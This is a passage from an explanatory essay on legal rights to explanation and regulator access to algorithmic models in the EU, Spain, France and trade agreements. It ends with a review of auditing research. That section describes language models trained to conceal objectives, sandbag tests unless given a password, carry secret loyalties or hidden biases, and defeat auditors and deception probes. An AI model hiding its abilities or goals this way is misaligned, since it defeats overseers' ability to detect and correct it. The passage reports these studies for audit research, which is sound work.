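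The right also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that it matters only for people who have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. That leaves mainly decisions in which a person takes part. In the lender's case of 5 March, for example, the model approved the loan and an employee refused it. The applicant would probably have no GDPR right to an explanation, because an employee made the decision. Under Article 86, the lender might object that it did not decide "on the basis of" an output that it ignored. If the applicant won that argument, the lender could give a short and very useful explanation, stating that the model had approved the loan and why the employee refused it.

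In other cases, the deployer could comply without saying much. Article 86 doesn't mention the logic of the model, so a lender might write only that the score was one of three things its staff considered. That would describe the system's role without explaining the score. CDBF thinks the Dun & Bradstreet judgment could influence how courts read Article 86, which might lead them to require a fuller explanation.

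It is also unclear when people can use the right. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the chapter that the EU postponed, but it depends on that classification. A lender could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

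### The French limit on self-revising algorithms

France has stricter rules for public authorities. In 2018, Parliament passed a law that let them base more individual decisions on an algorithm alone. Senators objected that if the algorithm rewrote its own rules, officials couldn't know the rules behind a decision. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld the law but set out its limits in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*.

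An authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm, and must explain the algorithm's main characteristics on request. The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which then can't rely on the algorithm alone. The algorithm must not use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health. The authority must also understand the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules "without the control and validation" of the authority therefore can't be the sole basis of a decision.

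Secrecy has a different effect here than in the Dun & Bradstreet case. If an authority can't disclose how an algorithm works without breaching a protected secret, it may not decide by that algorithm alone.

The ban on self-revision clearly covers a system that keeps learning without human supervision while people use it. It doesn't cover a model that an authority trains, tests and freezes, because that model applies the same weights to everyone until someone replaces them. An authority could retrain the model every month if officials approved each version first. How much these officials must understand is uncertain, since in practice they could validate only the behaviour their tests cover.

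But a frozen model can still fail the other requirements. The Conseil constitutionnel accepted the law because authorities would apply rules and criteria that they had "defined in advance", and would apply only the law in force. Officials who train a network choose its inputs, but the training produces the rule. If they train it on past decisions about a benefit, the network may learn clerks' mistakes and so apply a rule that no law contains. The duty to explain each case in detail is another obstacle. A frozen points table could meet all these requirements if its items followed the law. A large frozen network escapes the explicit ban, but authorities would find it hard to defend using one as the sole basis of a decision.

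The decision concerns public authorities, so it doesn't bind a private lender, and it limits only decisions that rest on an algorithm alone.

### Spain's order to disclose the BOSCO code

The public can't tell from an explanation of one refusal whether a system applies the law correctly to everyone. The Spanish foundation Civio, which monitors public institutions, tried to check this for BOSCO, government software that determines which poor or otherwise vulnerable customers get a discount on their electricity bills. The electricity company enters a customer's details and has to follow the green or red flag it sees, but a red flag comes without reasons.

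The foundation Civio asked for the program's source code in September 2018. The government provided test cases and a description of what the program does but withheld the code, and two lower courts upheld that decision. In *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025), Civio accused the government of using intellectual property as an excuse. The Tribunal Supremo ruled in Civio's favour in September 2025 in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025).

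Spain's Supreme Court accepted that the state owns the copyright in BOSCO. But copyright exists mainly to reward creators and protect their investment, which matters less when a public body writes a program to carry out a public duty. The court suggested that the state could guard against misuse by forbidding Civio to pass on the code or requiring confidentiality. Civio's right to check the code therefore doesn't necessarily mean that everyone can download it.

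The government also argued that attackers could use the code to find weaknesses and reach connected databases, which include data on disabilities and victims of gender-based violence. The Tribunal Supremo did not dispute the risk, but noted that all software carries it. If that risk justified refusal, nobody could obtain the code of any public program. Outside scrutiny can also improve security, and Spain had already published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

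Nor was the government's description enough. The code is meant to translate legal rules into a programming language, and only someone who has the translation can check it exactly. Suppose the law granted the discount to households with incomes of up to 12,000 euros, plus 3,000 for each child (the real rules are different), and a programmer wrote:

```
limit = 12000 + 3000 * max(0, children - 1)
if income <= limit: return "green"
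return "red"
```

The law sets an income limit of 18,000 euros for a family with two children, so such a family with an income of 17,000 qualifies. The program calculates a limit of 15,000 and shows a red flag. A description of the program would probably say that it adds 3,000 euros for each child, since that is what the programmer intended. Anyone who compares the first line with the law can see the error.

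### Why the same right is worth less for a learned model

If the government had trained a network on past decisions instead, the code might contain only this:

```
score = network(income, children)
```

The line of code is the same whether the network learned the law or the error, so a right to source code would have helped Civio very little. Civio would also need the weights, and would have to run the model instead of reading it. This is easy with only two inputs. Testing incomes from zero to 30,000 euros in steps of 100, for families with zero to nine children, takes 301 × 10 = 3,010 runs, and Civio could check each result against the law. For a private loan, no law states which applicants a lender must accept, so the same test would show what the model does but not whether it is right.

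It is unclear whether the BOSCO judgment extends to a model's weights. The Tribunal Supremo treated software as public information whatever its format, which favours disclosure. But it also relied on the fact that the state had created the program and the code contained no personal data. A private supplier would have a stronger commercial interest in secrecy, and some learned models can reveal pieces of their training data. The judges said only that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code, so each request will need its own weighing of interests.

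### Protection or empty explanations?

Supporters of these rights argue that a public algorithm functions as a regulation. The journal article *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) therefore calls for the same transparency for both, since they both settle decisions in advance. The Tribunal Supremo adds that automation multiplies errors. Faulty code harms everyone it is applied to, whereas a clerk who misreads a rule harms only the people whose cases that clerk handles. Civio claimed that BOSCO had refused the discount to widows and had asked large families for consent that the rules did not require. It made these claims before it had the code, so there are other ways to find errors, but it wanted the code to check for more.

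Critics reply that most people can do little with what they receive. Górski called technical explanations a regulatory fiction, and Data Protection Report cites research by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in which people who learned more about how an algorithm worked showed worse judgement on average. This supports the refusal to treat a formula as an explanation, but it is weaker evidence against giving the formula to a consumer group with its own experts. Enforcement is also slow. CK already had a final ruling in her favour and still waited three years for the Court of Justice to say what it required, which few people would do over a ten-euro contract.

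The value of an explanation depends largely on whether it could be shown to be false. If a lender writes "we considered your financial circumstances and payment history", the applicant has nothing to dispute. If it writes that it recorded debts of 12,000 euros and would have approved the loan at 11,000, the applicant can check the recorded debts against a bank statement, but someone has to run the model to confirm that the lower debt would have led to approval.

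## When may regulators and auditors inspect the model?

In the European Union, several authorities and auditors have powers that could let them run a lender's model and check the explanations it gives applicants. These powers depend on the kind of system, and the laws often refer to "source code" or "algorithms" without making clear whether these terms include the model's weights.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

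Credit scoring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so a national market surveillance authority will supervise the lender's model. For a bank, this is normally the financial supervisor. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, the authority gets full access to the documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing, as far as its tasks require. It can see the source code only if it gives reasons and meets two conditions:

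- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- Tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been insufficient, or the authority has exhausted them.

Article 74 treats the code as a last resort. That would be odd for a hand-written program, where the code is the decision rule, but it makes more sense for a learned model, because the authority may well find out more from the training data than from the code. However, the article doesn't mention the model's weights.

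Suppose the authority suspects that the lender's three-unit network sometimes favours people who have missed payments. It could obtain the old loan records, and eventually the code, and retrain the network. But different random starting values might produce a network that treats the disputed applicants differently, so the authority has to run the lender's own model to settle the question.

The authority has a good argument that it may inspect the model's weights. Article 74 leaves intact its general powers under the EU's market surveillance regulation. These include demanding technical information and access to embedded software, and reverse-engineering product samples. A trained network can't score anyone without its weights, so it would be strange to treat them as separate from the software.

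The lender could reply that the legislators mentioned the weights explicitly where they wanted access to include them. The European Commission's *Annex VII*, in the version before the 2026 amendments, covers notified bodies, which assess certain systems before they go on sale. These bodies can see the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", once all other reasonable means have failed. But providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own products, so the bodies with the clearest right to see weights will not normally examine the lender's.

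None of this is urgent for the lender yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
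| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, prohibited practices and transparency |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

An authority can demand source code only to check the high-risk requirements, so it could hardly justify demanding the lender's code before December 2027.

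### General-purpose models

The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. *Article 92* of the Act allows the office to evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies, if the information it has already requested is insufficient, or to investigate Europe-wide risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office must first consult the board of member states. The Commission can then request access through an API (an interface for sending inputs to a model from another program) or by other technical means, "including source code".

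Article 92 doesn't mention weights either, but the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, list source code and model weights as separate kinds of access. They also list access to the computers that host the model, and permission to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model runs. The European Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

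With this access, an evaluator could edit an agent's reasoning and run it again, which METR could not do with OpenAI's deactivated model. The list doesn't mention training data, but it is not exhaustive. Article 92 covers access to the model itself and gives source code only as an example, so the case looks weak if a provider argued in court that the Commission can't use an implementing regulation to add weights to what the Act allows.

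The Commission can also order the provider to switch off any logging that would track the evaluators' access. A provider who could read the evaluators' test questions might work out what they suspected and prepare its answers. But without logging, the provider has no record of its own if someone misuses the access.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to inspect the model. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff, and any contracts with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. It doesn't have to reject everyone who had such a contract. Doing so would exclude many of the people who know these models best. If a provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes these powers as unaffected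 by the Omnibus.

The Omnibus added further powers over AI systems, as distinct from the models inside them. According to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, these powers cover AI systems that belong to very large online platforms and search engines, with exceptions for financial institutions, law enforcement and others. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, AI Office officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. They can also order the company to give access to its AI system, explain it and keep relevant data, and can bring in outside auditors. Where national law requires a judge's permission for the inspection, the judge may check that it is not arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is necessary.

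### Powers over large platforms

For recommendation systems, the more important law so far is the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce the risks they create for society, including those from their recommender systems.

Every year, each of these companies has to pay an independent organisation to audit its compliance. It must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The auditors' fee can't depend on the result, and they can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year. But the company chooses its auditor, so a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

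Regulators have stronger powers and can require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems. During an inspection, the Commission can demand access to the company's algorithms and an explanation of them. It can also monitor a platform over time, with access to its databases and algorithms, and order it to keep documents.

The DSA doesn't define "algorithm". One of its introductory recitals says that regulators' requests for data may cover "training data and algorithms" where appropriate, but the legislators didn't mention weights. However, the DSA defines a recommender system as the automated system that suggests or ranks content, and in a system like X's, the ranking depends on a trained network. Granting access to the algorithm without the network's weights would make little sense, because it couldn't rank anything without them. A platform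 could still argue that the weights aren't covered, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on the question.

Academic researchers have a narrower right. They can request data about recommendations, such as how often teenagers saw a particular kind of video, but they have no express right to the model. A national regulator can approve researchers who study risks to society, are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. The platform must then provide the data that the regulator specifies, although it can propose an alternative if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. This procedure has been available since October 2025.

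| Power | Source code | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 74: national authorities | Yes, as a last resort | Not mentioned | Yes |
| AI Act, Annex VII: notified bodies | Not mentioned | Yes, as a last resort | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 92 and the rules of July 2026: Commission | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| DSA: Commission | Probably, as part of "algorithms" | Probably, as part of "algorithms" | Yes, where appropriate |
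| DSA: yearly auditors | Only as "relevant data" | Only as "relevant data" | Only as "relevant data" |
| DSA: approved researchers | No express right | No express right | Depends on the approved request |

### The investigations of X and TikTok

The Commission opened an investigation of X under the DSA in December 2023. In January 2025, it ordered X to keep internal documents and information about future changes to its recommender algorithms until the end of that year. It also asked for existing internal documents and for access to some of X's commercial APIs, so it could examine directly how posts spread.

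The order helped secure evidence that would otherwise have been easy to lose, since the public version of X's code was rarely up to date. But the Commission's announcement mentioned only documents and information, not copies of the trained model. If X kept the documents and overwrote the weights, the Commission could find out why engineers changed the model but could not run the old version.

In December 2025, the Commission fined X 120 million euros for deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and inadequate data access for researchers, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. The Commission could establish much of this from what users and researchers encountered on the site, without examining the ranking model.

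The next month, just after X published its rewritten code without the trained ranker, the Commission widened the investigation to cover X's switch to a Grok-based recommender. The only public basis for widening it was X's announcement of the switch, but the Commission needs only a suspicion to open proceedings. The Decoder expects the investigation to reveal how much of Grok's bias affects the ranking. It might, but the Commission could also establish a breach by showing that X had not assessed the risks properly, without measuring the bias.

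X's own risk reports may provide some of that evidence. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three yearly reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. She was studying sexualised images made with the chatbot, not the ranking of posts, but her finding points to a weakness in any audit that starts from a company's own assessment, because the company may leave out an important risk. The Commission had not decided the case when she wrote in December 2026.

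The investigation of TikTok, which began in February 2024, has come closer to the algorithm. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that features such as endless scrolling and the highly personalised recommender made the app addictive. IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) lists as evidence TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, and answers to the Commission's questions, along with published research and interviews with experts on subjects such as addiction, but no test of the model.

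On 6 November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announced a second finding, about "rabbit holes" of similar videos on subjects such as sadness and body image. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports more specifically that the Commission thinks the algorithm gives more weight to how long users watch a video than to their express wish to see less of something. A user who presses "not interested" but lingers over the next video about dieting may therefore get more videos about dieting.

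The Commission's short notice doesn't describe the evidence for this. The claim could rest on TikTok's documents or its answers to questions, but outsiders could also test it by having two accounts watch the same videos while only one presses the button. TikTok rejects the findings. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* quotes TikTok's statement that the Commission's claims "distort our platform's architecture".

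Someone with access to the live model could largely settle this dispute by scoring the same videos with each signal switched on and then off. Among other changes, the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal and to test the algorithm regularly. TikTok can still respond to the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

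Platforms have also resisted the weaker forms of access. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to data, according to EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds*.

### Trade agreements that protect source code

A country outside the EU that wants similar powers may have already given up some of them in a trade agreement. Many recent agreements forbid governments to demand source code from foreign companies. These clauses are meant to stop governments from making companies hand over their technology in return for market access, but they can also obstruct regulators.

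India and the EU published the text of their free trade agreement in February 2026. *How India’s New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (Kushe, 2026) compares it with India's agreement with the United Kingdom.

| | India-EU, Article 9.9 | India-UK, Article 12.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions for authorities | Investigations, inspections, examinations, enforcement and court proceedings; competition cases | Investigations, inspections, enforcement and court proceedings |
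| Descriptions of an algorithm outside the code, such as documentation | No express statement | Not protected |
| "Algorithmic accountability" | Not mentioned | Expressly recognised |
| Duty to preserve code for investigations | Not mentioned | Authorities may impose one |

Kushe argues that the exceptions in the EU text apply only once a case is under way. On her reading, India could examine a European credit model after people complained of discrimination, but could not audit all such models every year or test them before lenders used them. She also thinks companies could use the text to withhold documentation that describes the algorithm.

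The wording can also be read to allow routine inspections and examinations, such as a food authority's visits to restaurants that nobody has complained about. If the clause binds both sides, as is usual in trade agreements, the EU's own Article 74 also has to fit within these exceptions. Article 74 doesn't require an authority to wait for harm, only to show that other checks were insufficient. The EU could hardly defend that power and deny India the same one. But a regulator may decide not to inspect if it has to win this argument before a trade panel, so Kushe is right that India should have asked for clearer wording.

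The British text is less of a remedy than Kushe's comparison suggests, because it also ties access to investigations, inspections and proceedings. She describes it as a way to audit after an incident. The text's real advantages are that authorities can make companies preserve code and that documentation is not protected.

For learned models, much again depends on whether "source code" includes weights. If it does not, the EU text does not stop India from demanding them, or from requiring a company to let officials run its model. Under Article 74, by contrast, a narrow meaning would help the company. A European authority that argued for a broad meaning to obtain a lender's weights would therefore give European companies an argument they could use against India.

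Kushe also wants future agreements to require companies to keep input and output records, and to define a fixed version as the "stable unit of audit" for systems that retrain continuously. Without such a version, a company could preserve its code and still have no copy of the model that made a disputed decision. India can raise these points when the agreement comes up for review after five years.

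### The case for secrecy

Companies give three main reasons for keeping their models closed. A competitor who obtains the weights saves the cost of training, which may discourage investment. Nobody can take the weights back once a thief has copied them. People who know how a system decides can also manipulate it, as spammers would if they knew exactly what a filter looks for.

These are better arguments against publication than against a confidential inspection. A financial supervisor doesn't sell loans or apply for them, so the lender has little reason to fear that it will compete or cheat. Theft is a more serious concern, because every additional copy of the weights could be stolen. Authorities can reduce this risk by inspecting the model on the provider's own computers. The Commission's rules of July 2026 also require it to check an expert's security arrangements before the appointment.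 Under the same rules, if the company under investigation later asks for unredacted documents that contain other firms' secrets, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see them.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, add that the owner may want secrecy for other reasons, such as hiding bias or careless design, so they don't want the owner to decide what stays secret. They also define gaming narrowly. An applicant who moves a debt to a cousin's name for a week is gaming the model, but one who learns that 3,000 euros less debt would be enough, and pays off that amount, has become a better borrower. A company that objects to disclosure should have to show that gaming in this narrow sense is likely.

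They propose that the owner disclose information in stages, starting with facts that reveal little, such as how often the system is wrong and how its decisions are distributed across groups. If there were a large disparity, the owner would have to explain it or disclose more. For example, if the lender refused 10% of older applicants and 30% of younger ones, it would have to justify the difference, perhaps by describing its training data and the main features of the design. The disparity would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove discrimination.

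Checking error rates would avoid many disputes about secrets, but these rates are harder to obtain for loans than for some other decisions. The lender finds out whether the people it approved repaid, but never whether the people it refused would have. It can therefore count its wrong approvals but only estimate its wrong refusals, the errors that refused applicants care about.

New York City already requires an audit based only on results. Since July 2023, employers there have needed a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor to use certain automated hiring tools. If a tool selects 25% of men and 20% of women, the auditor reports a ratio of 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8 for women. The calculation doesn't require the source code or the weights, so the employer can keep them secret, but the auditor can't tell from it why the tool selects men more often.

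A regulator also has to know what to ask for, and often only employees know where the problem is. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposed protecting whistleblowers from trade-secret claims, when American legislators showed little interest in requiring transparency. California has since adopted a version of this idea for the largest AI developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. As passed in 2025, it also requires developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but it gives those evaluators no right to see the model.

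## Does deeper access help an auditor find more?

Few laws give an outside auditor a clear right to a model's weights, and companies will resist handing them over. Whether auditors should insist depends on how much they would miss if they could only query the model. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by planting faults in models and asking auditors to find them.

### Two views of testing from outside

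Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that querying a model doesn't reveal enough for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors test those they think relevant and miss failures that occur only on unusual ones. They also can't tell whether the model avoided a harmful answer or a filter removed it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

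With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results. The auditor could do all this on the company's own computers, as a regulator could.

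Google had taken the opposite position in 2021, when it lobbied the EU on the draft AI Act. It claimed there would "always be better methods" of checking a system's performance than access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is partly right about the source code of a learned model, but it is not an argument against giving auditors the weights.

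Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make a better case for outside testing. If a lender's model refuses a test applicant, nobody can dispute the refusal, whereas a worrying line of code or a skewed dataset may have had no effect. An auditor can also run the same test on every lender's model, however it was built, and repeat it after each update. Cen and Alur would make black-box access the minimum and add more for questions that queries can't answer, such as what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. But they think auditors often don't need full access to the development process.

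Both sides accept that queries are sometimes insufficient, but they disagree about how often. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access, the minimum an auditor can get, as typical of most current outside evaluations.

### How many cases an outside test needs

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor presumes that the system treats two groups alike, much as a court presumes innocence, and decides in advance what risk of a false accusation is acceptable. The auditor can then calculate how many cases are needed.

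Suppose a program wrongly rejects 10% of valid benefit claims from one group and 12% from another. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of accusing a fair program and wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With error rates p and q, the usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)².

The 7.84 comes from the two risks the auditor chose. Here, the formula gives

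7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,830.

The auditor therefore needs about 7,700 valid claims in total. Running them through the program takes little effort, but someone has to independently confirm that each claim was valid.

Rare failures take far more cases to detect. If the program fails on one claim in 10,000 from the first group and two in 10,000 from the second, the auditor needs about 235,000 claims from each group to show the difference. The auditor needs about 30,000 claims just to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure at least once, and about three million for a one-in-a-million failure. If a model misbehaves only after a particular ten-word phrase, random testing will almost certainly never reveal it.

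An auditor who can choose the inputs often needs fewer of them. If changing only the nationality on a claim would reverse 2% of decisions, testing 150 pairs of claims that differ only in nationality gives a 95% chance of finding at least one reversal. If the program has no randomness, one reversal proves that it uses nationality. Access to the weights can narrow the search further, as it did with the lender's three-unit network.

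### Models with few inputs

For models that take a short list of facts as input, the experiments support Cen and Alur's position. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small networks on simulated records of patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted a relationship in most of the networks, such as risk rising only when two laboratory values were both high, and asked GPT-6 Astra to describe what each network computed.

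When Astra had the weights in its prompt but could not run calculations, it found the relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights, but in only four of six on networks with 3,457. When it could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. In 12 of those attempts it could query the network but not see its weights, and its descriptions were about as accurate as in the 27 where it had the weights.

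The same researchers then used real data from 19,435 stroke patients in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They planted one large flaw in each of 24 models, such as a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated, and mixed these with eight clean models. Astra audited each model three times using only queries, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. For two of the clean models, Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights. This barely improved its descriptions, which accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the models' outputs with the weights and 94.7% without them.

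Astra was much worse at recognising a sound model. It listed an average of 10 problems for each flawed model and 17 for each sound one. Of the 1,089 reported problems that could be checked, 60% failed the test the researchers had set in advance. Most of these were real but small effects, though 15% of the 1,089 did not show up in the model at all. A regulator who treated every item as a finding would wrongly fault many sound models. Further queries to the model are enough to check each item.

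These models had only 25 inputs, and the instructions named the three kinds of flaw to look for. A conventional program, written by people who knew them, found all 24 flaws. The study is good evidence that queries can expose a large flaw of an expected kind, but it doesn't show what an auditor would find without knowing what to expect.

### Language models with planted behaviour

Language models are harder to test from outside because an auditor can't try every combination of words. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Those three had the weights and the training data, and they combined searches of the data with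 unusual prompts and analysis of the kind of internal features that circuit tracing uses. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed. Because it lacked both the weights and the data, its failure doesn't show which it needed.

Auditors did badly in a second game, even with deep access. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five language models. Two deliberately did badly in tests unless the prompt contained a password, while the other three were honest but had distracting habits such as double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were hiding their abilities. It wrongly flagged all three honest models and missed one of the other two, so it judged only one of the five correctly.

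The second team had relied heavily on the models' answers, which were misleading because the first team had trained the dishonest models to imitate a weaker model, so they made the same kinds of mistakes. A probe, which looks for a pattern associated with deception in a model's internal activity, correctly identified one of the dishonest models. But the honest models' odd habits also triggered it, and the auditors couldn't tell when to trust it.

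The auditors then got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on one correct example of a test answer restored the full ability of both dishonest models. However, the same training sometimes improved honest models too, and the auditors still judged only two of the five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a success rate. Because the first team was trying to defeat the auditors, the result is most relevant to audits where the owner wants to deceive the auditor.

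To make a comparison they could repeat, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each tool. After each investigation, it could make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and one correct guess counted as success.

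| Tool besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many chats in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose first words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Internal activity pushed towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the weights, but they require control over the raw text the model receives, which a public chat window doesn't normally offer. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated such users. None of the white-box tools revealed this behaviour.

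White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. For example, chat alone exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts, chat with internal features exposed it in eight, and the best query tools exposed it in 15. On models with the stronger training against confessing, white-box tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points.

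The agent was part of the problem. When it audited a model that cheated on programming tests, the internal features pointed to programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions. A more capable auditor might find more with the same tools.

*Pando* (2026) also found little benefit from looking inside models. Each of its 720 models decided cases with a small decision tree that used up to ten facts, much as a lender's model might. When the models explained their decisions faithfully, asking them worked at least as well as every white-box method.

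Internal access helps most when a model contains information that its answers don't reveal. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports strong internal signals for the female gender in a model that refused to state the user's gender. Kempf and colleagues missed a hidden assumption of this kind when they compared only the models' answers.

Training data can reveal more than either a model's answers or its weights. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that checking the training data flagged planted examples, while querying the finished model revealed little. This check works only if the owner hands over all the data.

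All these experiments used planted behaviour, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that the results may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Minder and colleagues found that training on one narrow subject can leave unusually clear traces inside a model, so white-box tools may do even less well on an ordinary commercial model.

### What an auditor needs besides the code

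An auditor with access to a model may still be unable to run it properly. Peng and Nair could test learned behaviour in only two of their 17 power-grid configurations, because only two suitable models came with both trained weights and a working way to run them. For the other 15, they used random weights, which can reveal faults in a model's design but not what it has learned.

They list what an auditor needs besides the source code. The examples apply this list to the lender's one-line formula and the applicant with an income of 32, a debt of 12 and one missed payment, whose correct score is −0.30.

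| Material | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Trained weights | The auditor can't calculate the score at all |
| Exact preparation of the data | The auditor enters euros instead of thousands of euros, gets 1,600 − 1,200 − 0.70 = 399.30, and reports an approval |
| Order of the columns | The auditor swaps income and debt, and gets 0.60 − 3.20 − 0.70 = −3.30 |
| Normalisation values | The auditor rescales the inputs differently from the lender |
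| A working program from case file to result | The auditor has to rebuild the missing steps and may introduce new errors |

Normalisation means putting inputs on a common scale, usually by subtracting the training data's average and dividing by its typical spread. If the average income was 40 and the spread 10, an income of 32 becomes −0.8. An auditor who uses the average of a new sample, say 30, gets +0.2, and the model treats a below-average earner as an above-average one. The software may give no warning, since both are valid numbers.

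Peng and Nair suggest that an owner that won't release the weights should run public tests itself and publish signed results. This is better than nothing, but as with signed logs, the signature doesn't show that the results are true.

The company that runs a live service may not have all these materials either. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that a business using someone else's model typically has the logs, written instructions, retrieved documents and records of tool use, but not the weights or training data. An auditor may therefore have to negotiate with the model's developer as well.

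### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

An auditor with excellent access can still be too dependent on the company to use it well. In 2024, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, complained that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024). Cen and Alur distinguish between external auditors, whom the company hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it doesn't. An external auditor may get more access by agreement but needs to keep the company as a client. The same problem affects the yearly audits of large platforms under the DSA.

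In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's plan lets embedded evaluators watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. By contrast, when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI supplied the datasets and METR had six days.

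Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture are off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* instead says Anthropic may cut these from a report. The difference matters most for the architecture. For example, the looped design of OpenAI's Astra may affect how much to trust its chain of thought, and an evaluator would need to see such a design to take this into account.

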